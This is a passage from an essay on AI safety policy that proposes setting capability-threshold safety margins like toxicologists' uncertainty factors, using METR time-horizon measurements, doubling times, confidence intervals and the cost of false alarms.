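METR's measurements fit the example fairly well. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours that November, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The margin from 2 to 8 hours therefore lasted between seven and ten months.

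A chemical does not become more toxic while a company installs filters, so a toxicologist's factor can stay the same for decades. An AI developer's factor buys time, and its size should depend on how much time the developer needs. If up to six months can pass between full tests and new safeguards take three months to install, the developer needs nine months. With a four-month doubling time, the factor is:

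2^(9/4) = about 4.8

With a seven-month doubling time, the factor would be about 2.4. This part of the margin can therefore be based on evidence and planning instead of convention. The margin would also include allowances for weak testing and skilled users.

A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for danger. If a model succeeds at an 8-hour task only one time in ten, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Where attackers can keep trying, the developer should define the danger level by a lower success rate, so the trigger would come earlier.

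### Would the numbers be too precise?

The measurements are much less exact than dividing 8 by 4 suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to complete them. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, so measurement error alone could exceed a factor of 4. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

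The rate of AI progress is better established than any one model's capability level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time of models' time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically off, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer can therefore estimate how long a margin will last more reliably than it can tell whether a model has already entered it.

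Toxicologists deal with imprecise data by starting from the lower confidence limit on a harmful dose, which is the cautious end of the range. An AI developer following the same approach would use the upper confidence limit on a model's ability. If the trigger were 20 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would not require action, but the upper limit of 66 hours would. If better tests narrowed the range to between 8 and 18 hours, the developer could wait. The developer would therefore benefit from measuring the model well, whereas a rule based on "no significant help" rewards a small study.

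A regulator could strengthen that incentive by requiring larger factors for poor data. Suppose a company that tests thoroughly may use a factor of 2, while one that relies on routine tests must use 10. If danger begins at 8 hours, the first company's trigger is 4 hours and the second's is 48 minutes. With a doubling time of four months, the first company could wait about nine months longer than the second before adding safeguards.

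### The cost of early alarms

Large factors produce absurdly low triggers on this scale. The toxicologists' factor of 100 would put the trigger at about five minutes. Four factors of 10, one for each gap in AI testing, would put it at about three seconds. GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, had a horizon of two seconds. Combining the factors as probabilities would reduce the total from 10,000 to about 1,000, as in toxicology, but the trigger would still be 29 seconds.

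Anthropic has already relaxed a threshold it came to consider too strict. Its 2023 policy required stronger protections once a model succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not justify those protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and preparation. If a model had passed the tests before then, Anthropic might have had to pause training to install safeguards it later considered unnecessary.

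Repeated false alarms would also give companies a reason to abandon the system. But the disruption from each one depends on what the threshold triggers. If a developer has safeguards ready, an early trigger means extra monitoring and some wrongly blocked requests. If it has none, the same trigger could stop a release for months. Modest uncertainty factors with graduated consequences are therefore easier to defend than a large factor that immediately triggers a pause.

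### How to check the factors afterwards

Any first set of factors for AI would be partly arbitrary, as the factor of 100 was. Toxicologists could later test that number against data on hundreds of chemicals. AI developers could run similar tests for some of the gaps if they keep old models and record their original estimates.

To set a factor for weak testing and later improvement, a developer would compare its estimate at release with the best performance anyone gets from the same model over the next year or two. If the later result was at most three times the estimate for 19 out of 20 models, a factor of 3 would have been enough for those 19. A single company releases too few major models to learn this quickly, and the newest may not behave like the old ones, so companies would need to pool their results and update the factor regularly.

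Measuring the gap between tests and real use requires trials with people, using harmless tasks that demand similar skills to those needed for dangerous ones. Researchers would have to run the trials on several generations of models and give the same models the standard tests. They could then see how much people's results improve as test scores rise, and whether experts gain more than novices.

The EU code already lists the accuracy of past assessments among the factors a safety margin should take into account. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. The AI Office could compare those forecasts with what happened and publish the typical error without revealing dangerous details.

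These checks could show whether a factor gives enough warning before a model reaches 8-hour tasks, but not whether 8 hours is the right danger level. To judge that, developers would need evidence linking task length to actual attacks, or would have to rely on the same expert judgements as the risk models.
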